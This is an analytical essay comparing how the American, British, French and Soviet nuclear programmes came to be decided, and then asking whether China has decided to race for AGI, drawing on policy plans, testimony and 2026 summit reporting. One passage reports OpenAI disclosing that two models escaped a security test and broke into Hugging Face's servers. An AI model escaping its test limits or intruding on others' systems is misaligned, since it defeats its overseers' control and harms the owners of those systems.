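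Supporters of the bomb meanwhile went directly to Truman. Senator McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy, wrote him a letter of about five thousand words calling the choice one of the gravest ever to face a president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In January they sent another paper asking to find out early whether the bomb would work and to do some planning for production, but they saw no need for a crash programme.

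This second paper seems to have convinced Truman. By 19 January he had told Acheson that it "made good sense" and that he hoped for an early report, according to Bundy's 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Newspapers had the story by then, and Truman wanted to act before public debate forced him to. Hewlett and Duncan concluded in *Atomic Shield*, the official history, that events had nearly settled the matter by the end of the month and that the three advisers only had to write a record supporting the one possible decision.

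Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met on the morning of 31 January. The State Department's draft recommended that the Commission find out whether the bomb was feasible, and that the president defer any decision to produce more than were needed for tests. Johnson asked to remove the deferral, and Acheson agreed. Lilienthal secured a general review of American strategy. He then argued that the review should come before the decision, because the country was relying on weapons of mass destruction without having examined why. Acheson largely agreed, but said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. Johnson already had an appointment with the president at half past twelve, so they went to see him then.

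The meeting at the White House lasted about seven minutes. In Bundy's account, which came from Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Lilienthal began his objections and Truman interrupted to say that there was now too much excitement to examine the issues quietly. Truman did not read the supporting analysis, and the accounts agree that he had come to the meeting to approve the recommendation.

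Allison's bargaining model fits the document well. Johnson removed one clause, Lilienthal gained a review, and nobody got everything he had asked for. The model explains the result less well, because Truman had been persuaded by a different paper twelve days before the bargain was complete. His own decision may be best dated to 19 January, although officially he could still have said no on the 31st.

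### What January settled and March added

Truman officially settled rather little. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to carry on developing every kind of atomic weapon, and that this covered the hydrogen bomb. In a private directive, he told it to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible. The Commission and the Defense Department were to agree on the scale and pace of the effort, and the military was to start work on the means of delivery.

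He had not ordered anyone to produce the bomb in quantity, or decided whether the country should stockpile it or when it might use it. In a warning to him quoted in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council review that Lilienthal had obtained, the three advisers had asked whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge those larger decisions. They expected a successful test to greatly increase the pressure to make the bombs.

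The next morning The New York Times reported that Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb built. His letter had ordered only that the Americans find out whether the bomb could work, but they did go on to build it. A Soviet spy who stole the letter would therefore have had a worse forecast than a Soviet diplomat who read the newspaper.

Officials then had to work out what the directive meant. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Pentagon's representative, Robert LeBaron, insisted at a meeting on 2 February that the Commission should produce more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than its tests would need, so that there would be enough for weapons if the tests succeeded. The acting chairman, Sumner Pike, asked whether the military had stated a need for the weapon. It had not, because it was waiting for the Commission to say what the weapon would cost, and the Commission could not plan production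 until the military said how many it wanted.

The Commission went ahead anyway. On 10 February Pike told Congress that the Commission was planning production beyond the needs of testing, which went slightly further than the president had asked. On the afternoon of the announcement, Los Alamos had received instructions by telegram to start on its plans without waiting for formal approval. As in Weiss's account, each official took a modest step that made sense on its own, and together they were answering a question Truman had left open.

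Truman himself was not reconsidering. The Federation of American Scientists recorded him saying on 9 February that he saw no need for a new approach to Moscow or a commission to review policy in light of the bomb. Bratman counts closing off alternatives in this way as one sign of an intention, and Truman did it a month before he signed anything about production.

A few days before Truman's announcement, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Officials feared that he had told Moscow about early American thinking on the Super, and this created pressure for a further order. On 24 February Johnson asked for an "all-out program". Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, knew of no recent intelligence that justified a different scale of effort, but thought it would be useful for the president to clear up the ambiguity in his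 January directive. On 10 March Truman approved a report, ordering the Commission to prepare for quantity production and authorising a test of the principles involved. The report included a warning that success was not guaranteed and that the tests could go no faster.

The March order made official what the Commission had already begun, but it also went further, because building the plants would take far more money and land than planning them. In July, Truman (1950) asked Congress for another $260 million for new plants, which he said were needed to further his directive of 31 January. He did not mention the March order, so anyone who read only the request would think he had decided on production the day he asked whether the bomb would work.

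On 31 January the United States intended to find out whether it could build the hydrogen bomb, and it was strongly disposed to build one if it could. Acheson saw that finding out would probably lead to building. But the government had adopted no rule that it would build the bomb if it worked, and had deliberately left out a sentence postponing the question. On 10 March it committed itself to being ready to produce the bomb. Even in 1952 the acting defence secretary, Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, described the existing programme as a satisfactory response to the directive "in terms of technical feasibility". He wanted to expand it because the current approach now looked likely to succeed.

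Bundy thought the drift had begun earlier, when the options were chosen. Truman heard about building the hydrogen bomb and about unilaterally refusing to, but nobody brought him the idea in Fermi and Rabi's minority report, which could have become a test ban that needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it. Truman did choose, and if he had refused, the programme would have stayed small for at least a while, but it is hard to call this a clear choice when other people had already narrowed his options.

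### France's bomb and its many governments

In the American case, a president decided after four months of argument. In France the process lasted more than a decade, and it is much harder to say who was in charge. The Fourth Republic had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958. Lawrence Scheinman argued in a 1965 book on French atomic policy that the bomb grew out of the work of a small group of officials, scientists and soldiers, with support from a few politicians, while successive cabinets avoided the question.

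Charles de Gaulle's provisional government set up an atomic energy commissariat in October 1945. In July 1952 the National Assembly approved a five-year plan that included reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, to make plutonium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. Félix Gaillard, the junior minister responsible, presented the plan as energy policy, and the deputies did not vote to build a bomb. But they approved the most expensive part of making one, and they rejected a Communist amendment that would have ruled out military use.

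The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, held a meeting about nuclear weapons on 26 December 1954. Participants later disagreed about whether he had approved a secret programme or only further studies, and he lost office in February without signing a formal order to build a bomb. Within days of the meeting, the atomic energy commissariat had a unit for weapons work, called the Bureau of General Studies, a name that did not reveal its purpose. Mendès France's successor, Edgar Faure, said publicly in April 1955 that France would not make nuclear weapons. On 20 May, three of his ministers signed a secret agreement to pay for the commissariat's work, including its military side.

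Guy Mollet took office in early 1956 as an opponent of a French bomb. On 30 November, weeks after the Suez crisis had shown how little France could rely on the United States, his armed forces ministry and the atomic energy commissariat agreed to prepare for a test explosion. On 11 April 1958 Félix Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed an order for a test early in 1960. The Assembly brought down his government four days later. De Gaulle returned to power in June and kept to the timetable, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960.

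Scheinman's account is convincing for the years before 1955, although Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commissariat, and several army officers did want a bomb and worked hard to get one. They had no power to commit France, but could make sure that each new government found the work further along than the last had.

French policy had begun to look deliberate by the summer of 1955, if the test is whether a state works round obstacles. After Faure, the prime minister, publicly disavowed a bomb, his ministers privately found the money for it. The strongest evidence that the state itself was committed is the agreement of November 1956, which gave two parts of the government a shared aim and divided the tasks between them. Gaillard's order of 1958 set a test date for a bomb that France was already building. A foreign spy in Faure's cabinet in April 1955 could have accurately reported his promise,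 but a spy in the Bureau of General Studies would have learned much more about the bomb.

### Washington, London and Moscow

Other governments gave clearer orders, although each built on earlier work. American scientists had been studying uranium for a government committee since 1939. On 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, told Franklin Roosevelt that British scientists thought a bomb feasible. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether one could be built and what it would cost, but to come back for permission before going further. Bush returned with a plan for the army to start building plants, at an estimated cost of about $85 million, and Roosevelt approved it on 17 June 1942. On 28 December he approved the full programme, which by then was expected to cost at least half a billion dollars.

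Bundy dated Roosevelt's decision to 1941. In October of that year Roosevelt did decide to make a serious attempt at the science, but he explicitly reserved the decision to build, which he then made in two steps as the evidence improved and the cost rose. Truman's decisions in 1950 followed much the same sequence, except that his advisers removed the sentence in which he would have said, as Roosevelt had, that he would decide about construction separately.

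A clear order to build a bomb also did not settle whether to drop it. Roosevelt had made the commitment step by step, and Truman inherited it as a schedule. Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, describing Truman's part in 1945 as basically "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

Clement Attlee's government in Britain came closest to making a decision in the usual sense. On 8 January 1947 six ministers met as a secret committee, GEN 163, to consider a paper from Lord Portal, who was in charge of producing fissile material. Portal set out three options: make no bomb, develop one through the usual departments, or develop one under special arrangements for secrecy. The ministers chose the third. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not let the Americans keep a monopoly.

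The choice was less open than the paper made it seem. Attlee's ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, and the air staff had asked for a bomb in August 1946. Attlee had also chosen who would decide. The chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, had objected in October 1946 to the cost of a uranium enrichment plant, and neither was on the new committee. The full cabinet had no say, and Parliament learned about the programme only from a brief answer to a planted question in May 1948. Still, six people were given the option of not building a bomb, a clearer choice than Truman's advisers gave him, and they rejected it. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952.

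Stalin approved renewed research on uranium in September 1942, and by the following spring Igor Kurchatov was running a small laboratory. It remained a minor project until the summer of 1945, although Soviet spies were supplying it with excellent information from Los Alamos. On 20 August, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a State Defence Committee decree creating a special committee with power to draw on the whole economy. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, which ran the police and the labour camps. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

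The Soviet decree is the clearest case in the group of a programme begun by decision. Within months of it, money and people were moving on a completely different scale, and hardly anything before it would have forced Stalin to issue it. A spy in Moscow would have found a scientific hedge in July 1945 and a crash programme in September. The useful forecast for analysts in Washington in July was how Stalin would react to an American bomb, and they could have thought about that without knowing anything about Kurchatov.

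### Who could have stopped them?

A programme's starting date matters less to a rival than the point after which nobody is likely to stop it. The table gives a rough estimate of that point for each programme.

| Programme | Work before the main order | Main orders | Who could have stopped it | Until when, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | research from 1939 | 9 Oct 1941, 17 June and 28 Dec 1942 | Roosevelt | cheaply until mid-1942, but at the risk of a German bomb; about $2 billion spent by 1945 |
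| Soviet atomic bomb | small laboratory from 1943 | 20 Aug 1945 | Stalin | at any time, if he would accept an American monopoly |
| British atomic bomb | plutonium reactor approved Dec 1945 | 8 Jan 1947 | Attlee, or a cabinet that knew | fairly cheaply in January 1947; nearly £100 million spent by 1951 |
| American hydrogen bomb | theory from before 1945 | 31 Jan and 10 March 1950 | Truman | cheaply in money until March 1950; in politics, hardly at all after mid-January |
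| French atomic bomb | commissariat from 1945, plutonium plan from 1952 | 30 Nov 1956, 11 April 1958 | a prime minister willing to fight his own officials | fairly cheaply until late 1954; after 1956 only by abandoning a joint military programme |

Stopping a programme could become politically difficult long before much money had been spent on it. When Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, the United States had paid for some theory and a few calculations, yet Acheson already thought that delay was impossible. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and calculated that the Americans could have done nothing until the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb and still have matched them in time. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought no president could have survived the political reaction to waiting. If he was right, Truman could realistically have refused only from October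 to about the middle of January, and he spent most of that time waiting for his committee.

Drift is easiest when a step is useful whatever the government later decides. In the spring of 1950, nobody at Los Alamos could promise that a hydrogen bomb would work. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, thought the people working on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been more confident of success. The Commission therefore looked for a reactor that could make either tritium for the new weapon or plutonium for ordinary bombs, and chose one cooled by heavy water. According to Hewlett and Duncan, this flexibility was a large part of the design's appeal. It was a sensible precaution, and it let officials defend the plants without having to defend the hydrogen bomb. The French reactors at Marcoule had the same advantage.

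Other steps closed off alternatives. In March 1950 the Commission indefinitely postponed a reactor that General Electric had hoped would generate electricity and make its own fuel, partly because its engineers were needed for military work. Du Pont, the company the Commission wanted for the new plants, insisted on a letter from Truman saying the project was vital to national security. The company was refusing to let the government drift into a commitment without a signature.

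Bush made a last attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb in early 1952, urging Acheson to postpone the first full test and arguing that a ban would be impossible afterwards. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum. Nobody took the idea to Truman, who still had the legal power to cancel the test, and the United States exploded the device on 1 November.

In most of these programmes, research built up first and an order later ratified it. The effects of these orders ranged from Stalin's, which changed almost everything, to Gaillard's, which changed little except the timing. We can judge an order's effect by asking what would have happened if the leader had refused to sign it. Without Truman's approval in March, the Commission would probably have gone on making plans, but it could not have built the plants.

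### What the archives leave out

Some of this drift may be an illusion created by the records. Committees keep minutes of every small step, but a leader who makes up his mind in private leaves no record. Historians then find months of memos and no moment of choice, and conclude that there wasn't one. If they had overheard the right conversation, they might see the same programme as a decision that officials spent a year carrying out.

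This is a reasonable worry. Bundy could study only the American side of the race for the hydrogen bomb, because Soviet sources did not give the date when Stalin and his scientists agreed to build one. The official American history has limits too, since by Richard Hewlett's own account Atomic Energy Commission officials could alter the text he wrote with Duncan. Even the record of the Cuban missile crisis, which historians have studied more closely than almost any other, is far from complete. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that the public could see less than half of the American records, and noted that Kennedy's most private conversations with his brother mostly went unrecorded.

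Truman's case shows how the error can arise. The formal record dates his decision to 31 January, after his advisers had finished their report. If the note of what he said on 19 January had not survived, he would appear to have been undecided during the last twelve days and steered by his advisers.

But records can also mislead in the other direction, by making drift look like a decision. Governments keep orders because people need them to spend money. Official historians and people who organise anniversaries like to have a date, and they tend to overlook moments such as Pike telling Congress that his production plan went a little further than his instructions. A historian with only the directive of 31 January and Truman's request to Congress in July would see a president who decided to build a bomb and then paid for it.

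A hidden decision should also have effects. If a French prime minister had secretly decided on a bomb in 1952, the commissariat would have had good reason to start designing one, but its weapons unit dates from the end of 1954. The delay makes a secret decision in 1952 less likely than the simpler explanation, that the deputies wanted reactors and were content to leave the question of a bomb alone. It doesn't rule out a secret decision, because the prime minister might have told the commissariat to wait for the plutonium. If the missing conversation turned out to be one in which Guillaumat privately resolved to build a bomb, historians would learn what he intended, but France would still have needed a government to agree with him.

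## Has China decided to race for AGI?

Foreign analysts have spent years searching Chinese policy documents for signs that the government intends to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can. They disagree about what the documents show. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation paper, called AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's planners. Six months later Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Both relied on many of the same official plans.

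A state races for AGI when it directs its money, powers and priorities toward reaching AGI before a rival. To show that China has decided to do this, an analyst would need evidence that its leaders are aiming for AGI in particular and are determined to reach it first. Evidence that they want useful AI would not be enough, since most governments want that.

### What Chinese leaders have put on paper

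In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its research topics included mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence". In October 2018 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leaders. He described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Johnson acknowledged that Xi did not use the term AGI.

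The Politburo first used the term "AGI" in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

That August the State Council (国务院, 2025) issued guidelines for AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It wanted the adoption rate of smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks themselves) and similar applications to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described this as a goal to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which is well beyond what the guidelines say.

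China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, in March 2026. It guides policy until 2030 and is the first plan since the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as DigiChina's *Forum* noted. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and ends with the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which the researcher Zilan Qian translated as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" in the ChinaTalk essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

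The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complained that the planners had given less than half a sentence of a 140-page document to the most important invention in history, and concluded that they probably didn't understand what they were writing about. But they may have understood it and cared more about other things.

The sentence is weak evidence that China has decided to race for AGI. It shows that AGI is now an approved aim of national research, but it gives no date, budget or responsible agency, and "explore" is a cautious verb. The planners used much stronger language about semiconductors. According to Chan, the same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls. The AGI wording is also almost the same as a phrase in measures the city of Beijing published in 2023, "exploring new paths toward AGI". The idea had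 risen from a city government to the national plan in three years, but the national planners may simply have borrowed familiar wording.

The two elements of a race, a rival to beat and AGI as the goal, also appear in different places. Xi's statements of 2018 and 2025 are about beating rivals in AI generally, while the Five-Year Plan's sentence on AGI mentions no rival. Gao Wen, the head of a state-backed laboratory who had once briefed Xi on AI, came closest to combining the two. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and he called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Gao has influence, but he cannot commit the government.

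### The case that AGI is central

Johnson wrote before the Five-Year Plan came out, and his argument doesn't rest on any single phrase. He argued that the party treats frontier research and the use of AI across the economy as two parts of one strategy. Applications bring growth and political support, which help pay for research, and research gives China control of the technology. If he is right, the official emphasis on using AI in factories and hospitals is not evidence that the leadership is indifferent to AGI.

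He also showed that parts of the Chinese state have backed AGI research for years. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Song-chun, a computer scientist who had returned from Los Angeles. The institute's brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (通研院, 2026), lists special classes on general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities, a national key laboratory opened in 2023, and a training programme backed by the education ministry. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for general AI applications in late 2023, and Anhui's drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) likewise found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring alternative routes to AGI.

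Johnson is much less convincing when he moves from these projects to the claim that AGI is a national priority. He wrote that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" and that the 2025 session tacitly endorsed AGI, but in both cases he supplied that aim himself. He also wrote that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although the targets in the AI+ guidelines measure how widely people use devices and agents. A government could meet those targets with AI that falls far short of AGI.

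His argument about the two halves of the strategy has another problem. If support for frontier research and support for ordinary applications both count as evidence that China is pursuing AGI, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count against it.

Spending is a useful check on the official language. ChinaTalk found that when the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, the projects were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 specialised AI chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters about a hundred times as large. The ministry also grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain implants and the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, but this covered the whole industry, including robotics, new materials and low-flying aircraft.

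### The case that China is running other races

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in September 2025, called the story of a two-country race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". It contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Chan gave the fullest version of this case. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly competing in other ways, by making AI models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into robots, cars and phones. Chinese laboratories release many of their best models for anyone to download, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.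 Chan did see one effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but its purpose was to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors.

These facts may mean that China prefers cheap, practical AI, or that it has to settle for it. Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American export controls also limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A government in this position would encourage efficient models even if it wanted AGI more than anything else.

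ChinaTalk made the same point in early 2025, in an imagined debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer said that China would build enormous computing clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small and often underused data centres. On this view, China mainly lacked anyone who believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place.

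The government's choices are more revealing when speed conflicts with something else it wants. After Washington relaxed its export controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect China's own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips. The technology company Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, but it had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and approve the bot's public release.

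But the chip limits are weaker evidence against a longer race. If Xi expects the competition to last for a decade and fears that Washington will cut off supplies again, he has good reason to accept fewer chips now. Chan therefore makes a strong case in his testimony that China had not decided to sprint. His statement that its policymakers do not have AGI as a goal is harder to support, especially since the plan published the month before had called for researchers to explore paths to it.

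### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term in all these documents, 通用人工智能, can mean artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers tax questions is general-purpose AI, even if it is far from matching people at most intellectual work.

The difference mattered after the Politburo meeting of 2023, because an English reader who saw "AGI" in a translation could conclude that China's leaders had adopted the goal of DeepMind and OpenAI. Party newspapers often explain major announcements, and a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily* explained this one. It distinguished general-purpose AI from specialised AI and described the general kind as still in its early stages. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took this to mean that the leaders were thinking about systems like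 ChatGPT.

The meaning of 通用人工智能 had probably changed by 2026. Qian thought that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in the 2017 plan, but not in the Five-Year Plan, which deals separately with AGI and with general-purpose large models. Johnson traced one continuous goal from 2017 to 2025, but some of that continuity may come from using the same English words for the term after its meaning had shifted. The distinction between AGI and large models also weakens his evidence from a June 2025 meeting, at which the industry ministry told officials to plan for general-purpose large models. They could do that without pursuing AGI.

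Even people who clearly mean AGI may have different machines in mind. Many researchers at the leading American companies expect to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. Qian found that many prominent Chinese scientists expect AGI to need experience of the physical world. The system would learn to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, act through a robot body, and learn from the results. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this kind of research in China, describes three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and then robots interact with the real world. This route would take much longer than the American one.

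So a Chinese official who says that AGI is a distant goal may mean something an American company would not need to build. Chinese organisations may also describe their own work in different terms from American ones. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Many people in Silicon Valley would call this early recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the phrase. Qian concluded that mentions of AGI in speeches and plans are a poor guide to how hard China is pushing at the frontier.

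This applies to both sides of the dispute. VandeHei counted 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan, five times as many as in the previous one. The increase shows that AI has become a much bigger subject, but not what the government wants AI to become.

### Whose aim is it?

The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." His company's R1 model persuaded many foreigners in early 2025 that China could compete at the frontier. In early 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, also called AGI his company's ultimate goal. He defined it as AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, and argued that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had made superintelligence the ultimate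 goal.

Other executives are less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems of development. Some of the stronger statements may be advertising. Zhang Peng of Z.ai, another AI company, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public.

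Liang and Wu can commit their companies, and Wu has committed a great deal of money, but neither can commit China. In early 2025 Liang met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, which ChinaTalk's Believer took as serious recognition from the state. The Skeptic pointed out that Liang's talk with Li was about the government's annual work report, which went on to mention AI+, wider use of large models, and AI-equipped phones and computers. If Liang had asked for help with AGI, nothing in the report indicated that he had got it.

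ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, particularly on government policy. It also criticized the question "Is China racing to AGI?", which "assumes a monolith where none exists". Ministries, cities, state banks and private companies all spend money on AI for their own reasons. By List and Pettit's standard, the Chinese state intends to build AGI only if these bodies pursue it together and work around obstacles. China does pursue semiconductors this way, but there is much less public evidence that it pursues AGI this way.

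The founders and the state aren't clearly separate, however, and Qian thought that people who believed in AGI were gaining influence. She described China's leaders as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will transform everything. In her account, the push for AGI in China comes from below. Scientists at state-backed laboratories present their research as a contribution to AI+ because the government has said it will support AI+. Some of their language then reaches national policy. The Five-Year Plan lists AI that combines text with images and sound, AI agents, robots and swarms of agents, which is close to how leading scientists had described the path to AGI in speeches. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at the session where Xi spoke.

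This resembles the early years of France's bomb programme. But similar wording is only modest evidence of influence, because drafters of a technology plan are bound to consult scientists, and everyone in the field was talking about agents and robots by 2025. A professor can also brief the Politburo without persuading it. Qian's account is still the most plausible one available, because it explains why AGI keeps appearing in official documents and why it has received so little money.

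### From the summer of 2026 to the Shenzhen talks

China's leaders have said much more about powerful AI since the summer, mostly about keeping control of it. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that everyone must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reported that he also promoted open-source AI and a larger role for China in setting international rules in the speech. He warned that unequal access to AI could create a new historical injustice. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected this warning to China's memory of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

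Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would make sense for a government that wanted to reach AGI first and keep its lead, while giving the models away makes more sense for one that wants the world to depend on Chinese technology. Both policies were evidently under consideration in July, which suggests that the government had not settled on either.

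Party publications show the same mixture. In June, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in the magazine 红旗文稿, carried an essay by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a tool of production rather than a separate mind. He thought global competition was shifting from the size of models to their use in industry, where China is strong. But he regretted that China had usually followed breakthroughs made elsewhere, and wanted it to lead.

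In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped the limits of a security test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, the commentator 钟言 (2026) treated this as a sign that people could really lose control of AI, but insisted that refusing to develop it was never the answer. A week later Chongqing's government (重庆市人民政府, 2026) issued its own plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*. Its main targets included the 90 per cent adoption rate from the AI+ guidelines and an AI industry worth 250 billion yuan.

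The strongest language came on 16 November, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, signed 青原 (2026), warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals different from the ones people expected, and might even threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), published on the journal's website, repeated the warning on 27 November. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest statement on the subject in so authoritative a publication, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers thought the essay might express only the journal's own view.

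ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that anyone who worries about AI destroying humanity must already believe that extremely powerful AI is possible. By that reasoning, the essay is good evidence that an important party journal now takes the possibility seriously. But leaders who think an intelligence explosion is coming may want either to slow it down or to make sure it happens in their own country. The essay called for international governance but not for slower development. Its timing also suggests that it may have had a diplomatic purpose.

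In September, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen later that autumn, Trump said they had not gone into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The shared name is therefore almost no evidence of what Xi wants to build.

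At the Shenzhen talks, Xi asked for joint work on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's short published record of the meeting adds little. Xi could have taken these positions whether he had decided to race for AGI or decided against it.

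Chinese companies have become more open about self-improvement. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Qian's observation that Chinese laboratories avoided such language was out of date by November. The LessWrong post describes the companies as believing in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though its author offers this only as an impression.

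### Sorting the evidence

The table sorts the main evidence by what it shows about the Chinese state. Some of it shows that the state has decided to do something other than race for AGI.

| Evidence | What it shows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ targets for 2027 and 2030 | a decision to spread AI through the economy | they have dates and numbers, and local governments are adopting them |
| the semiconductor programme | a decision to become self-sufficient in chips | the state has kept at it for years and accepts heavy costs |
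| AGI aims of Liang and Wu | decisions by companies | neither man can commit the state |
| Xi's statements of 2018 and April 2025 | a disposition not to fall behind in AI | they concern rivalry, but not AGI in particular |
| state support for AGI institutes and the clause in the Five-Year Plan | a disposition to keep the route to AGI open | the support is real but small, and the clause has no date or budget |
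| slow licensing and limits on H200 imports | a disposition to put control and self-reliance before speed | each delayed Chinese companies or cost them computing power |
| the Politburo's use of the term in 2023 | neither | it may have meant general-purpose AI |
| efficient models and small computing clusters | neither | a shortage of chips and money could explain both |
| the *Qiushi* warning and the talks with Trump | neither | they are consistent with racing and with restraint |

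The public record contains no decision by the Chinese state to race for AGI, but Johnson's evidence suggests a fairly strong disposition to do so. China's leaders hate depending on foreign technology, have funded AGI research on a small scale, and have told scientists to continue. If they became convinced that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, they would probably try to build it first. They would already have chips, power stations, robot factories and trained researchers acquired for other purposes.

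It is much harder to say how close they are to being convinced. Before the *Qiushi* essay, an analyst could reasonably have said that the idea of an intelligence explosion had little standing in the party. That is no longer safe to assume. The change took place within a year, during which Chinese companies also began to talk openly about AI that trains itself.

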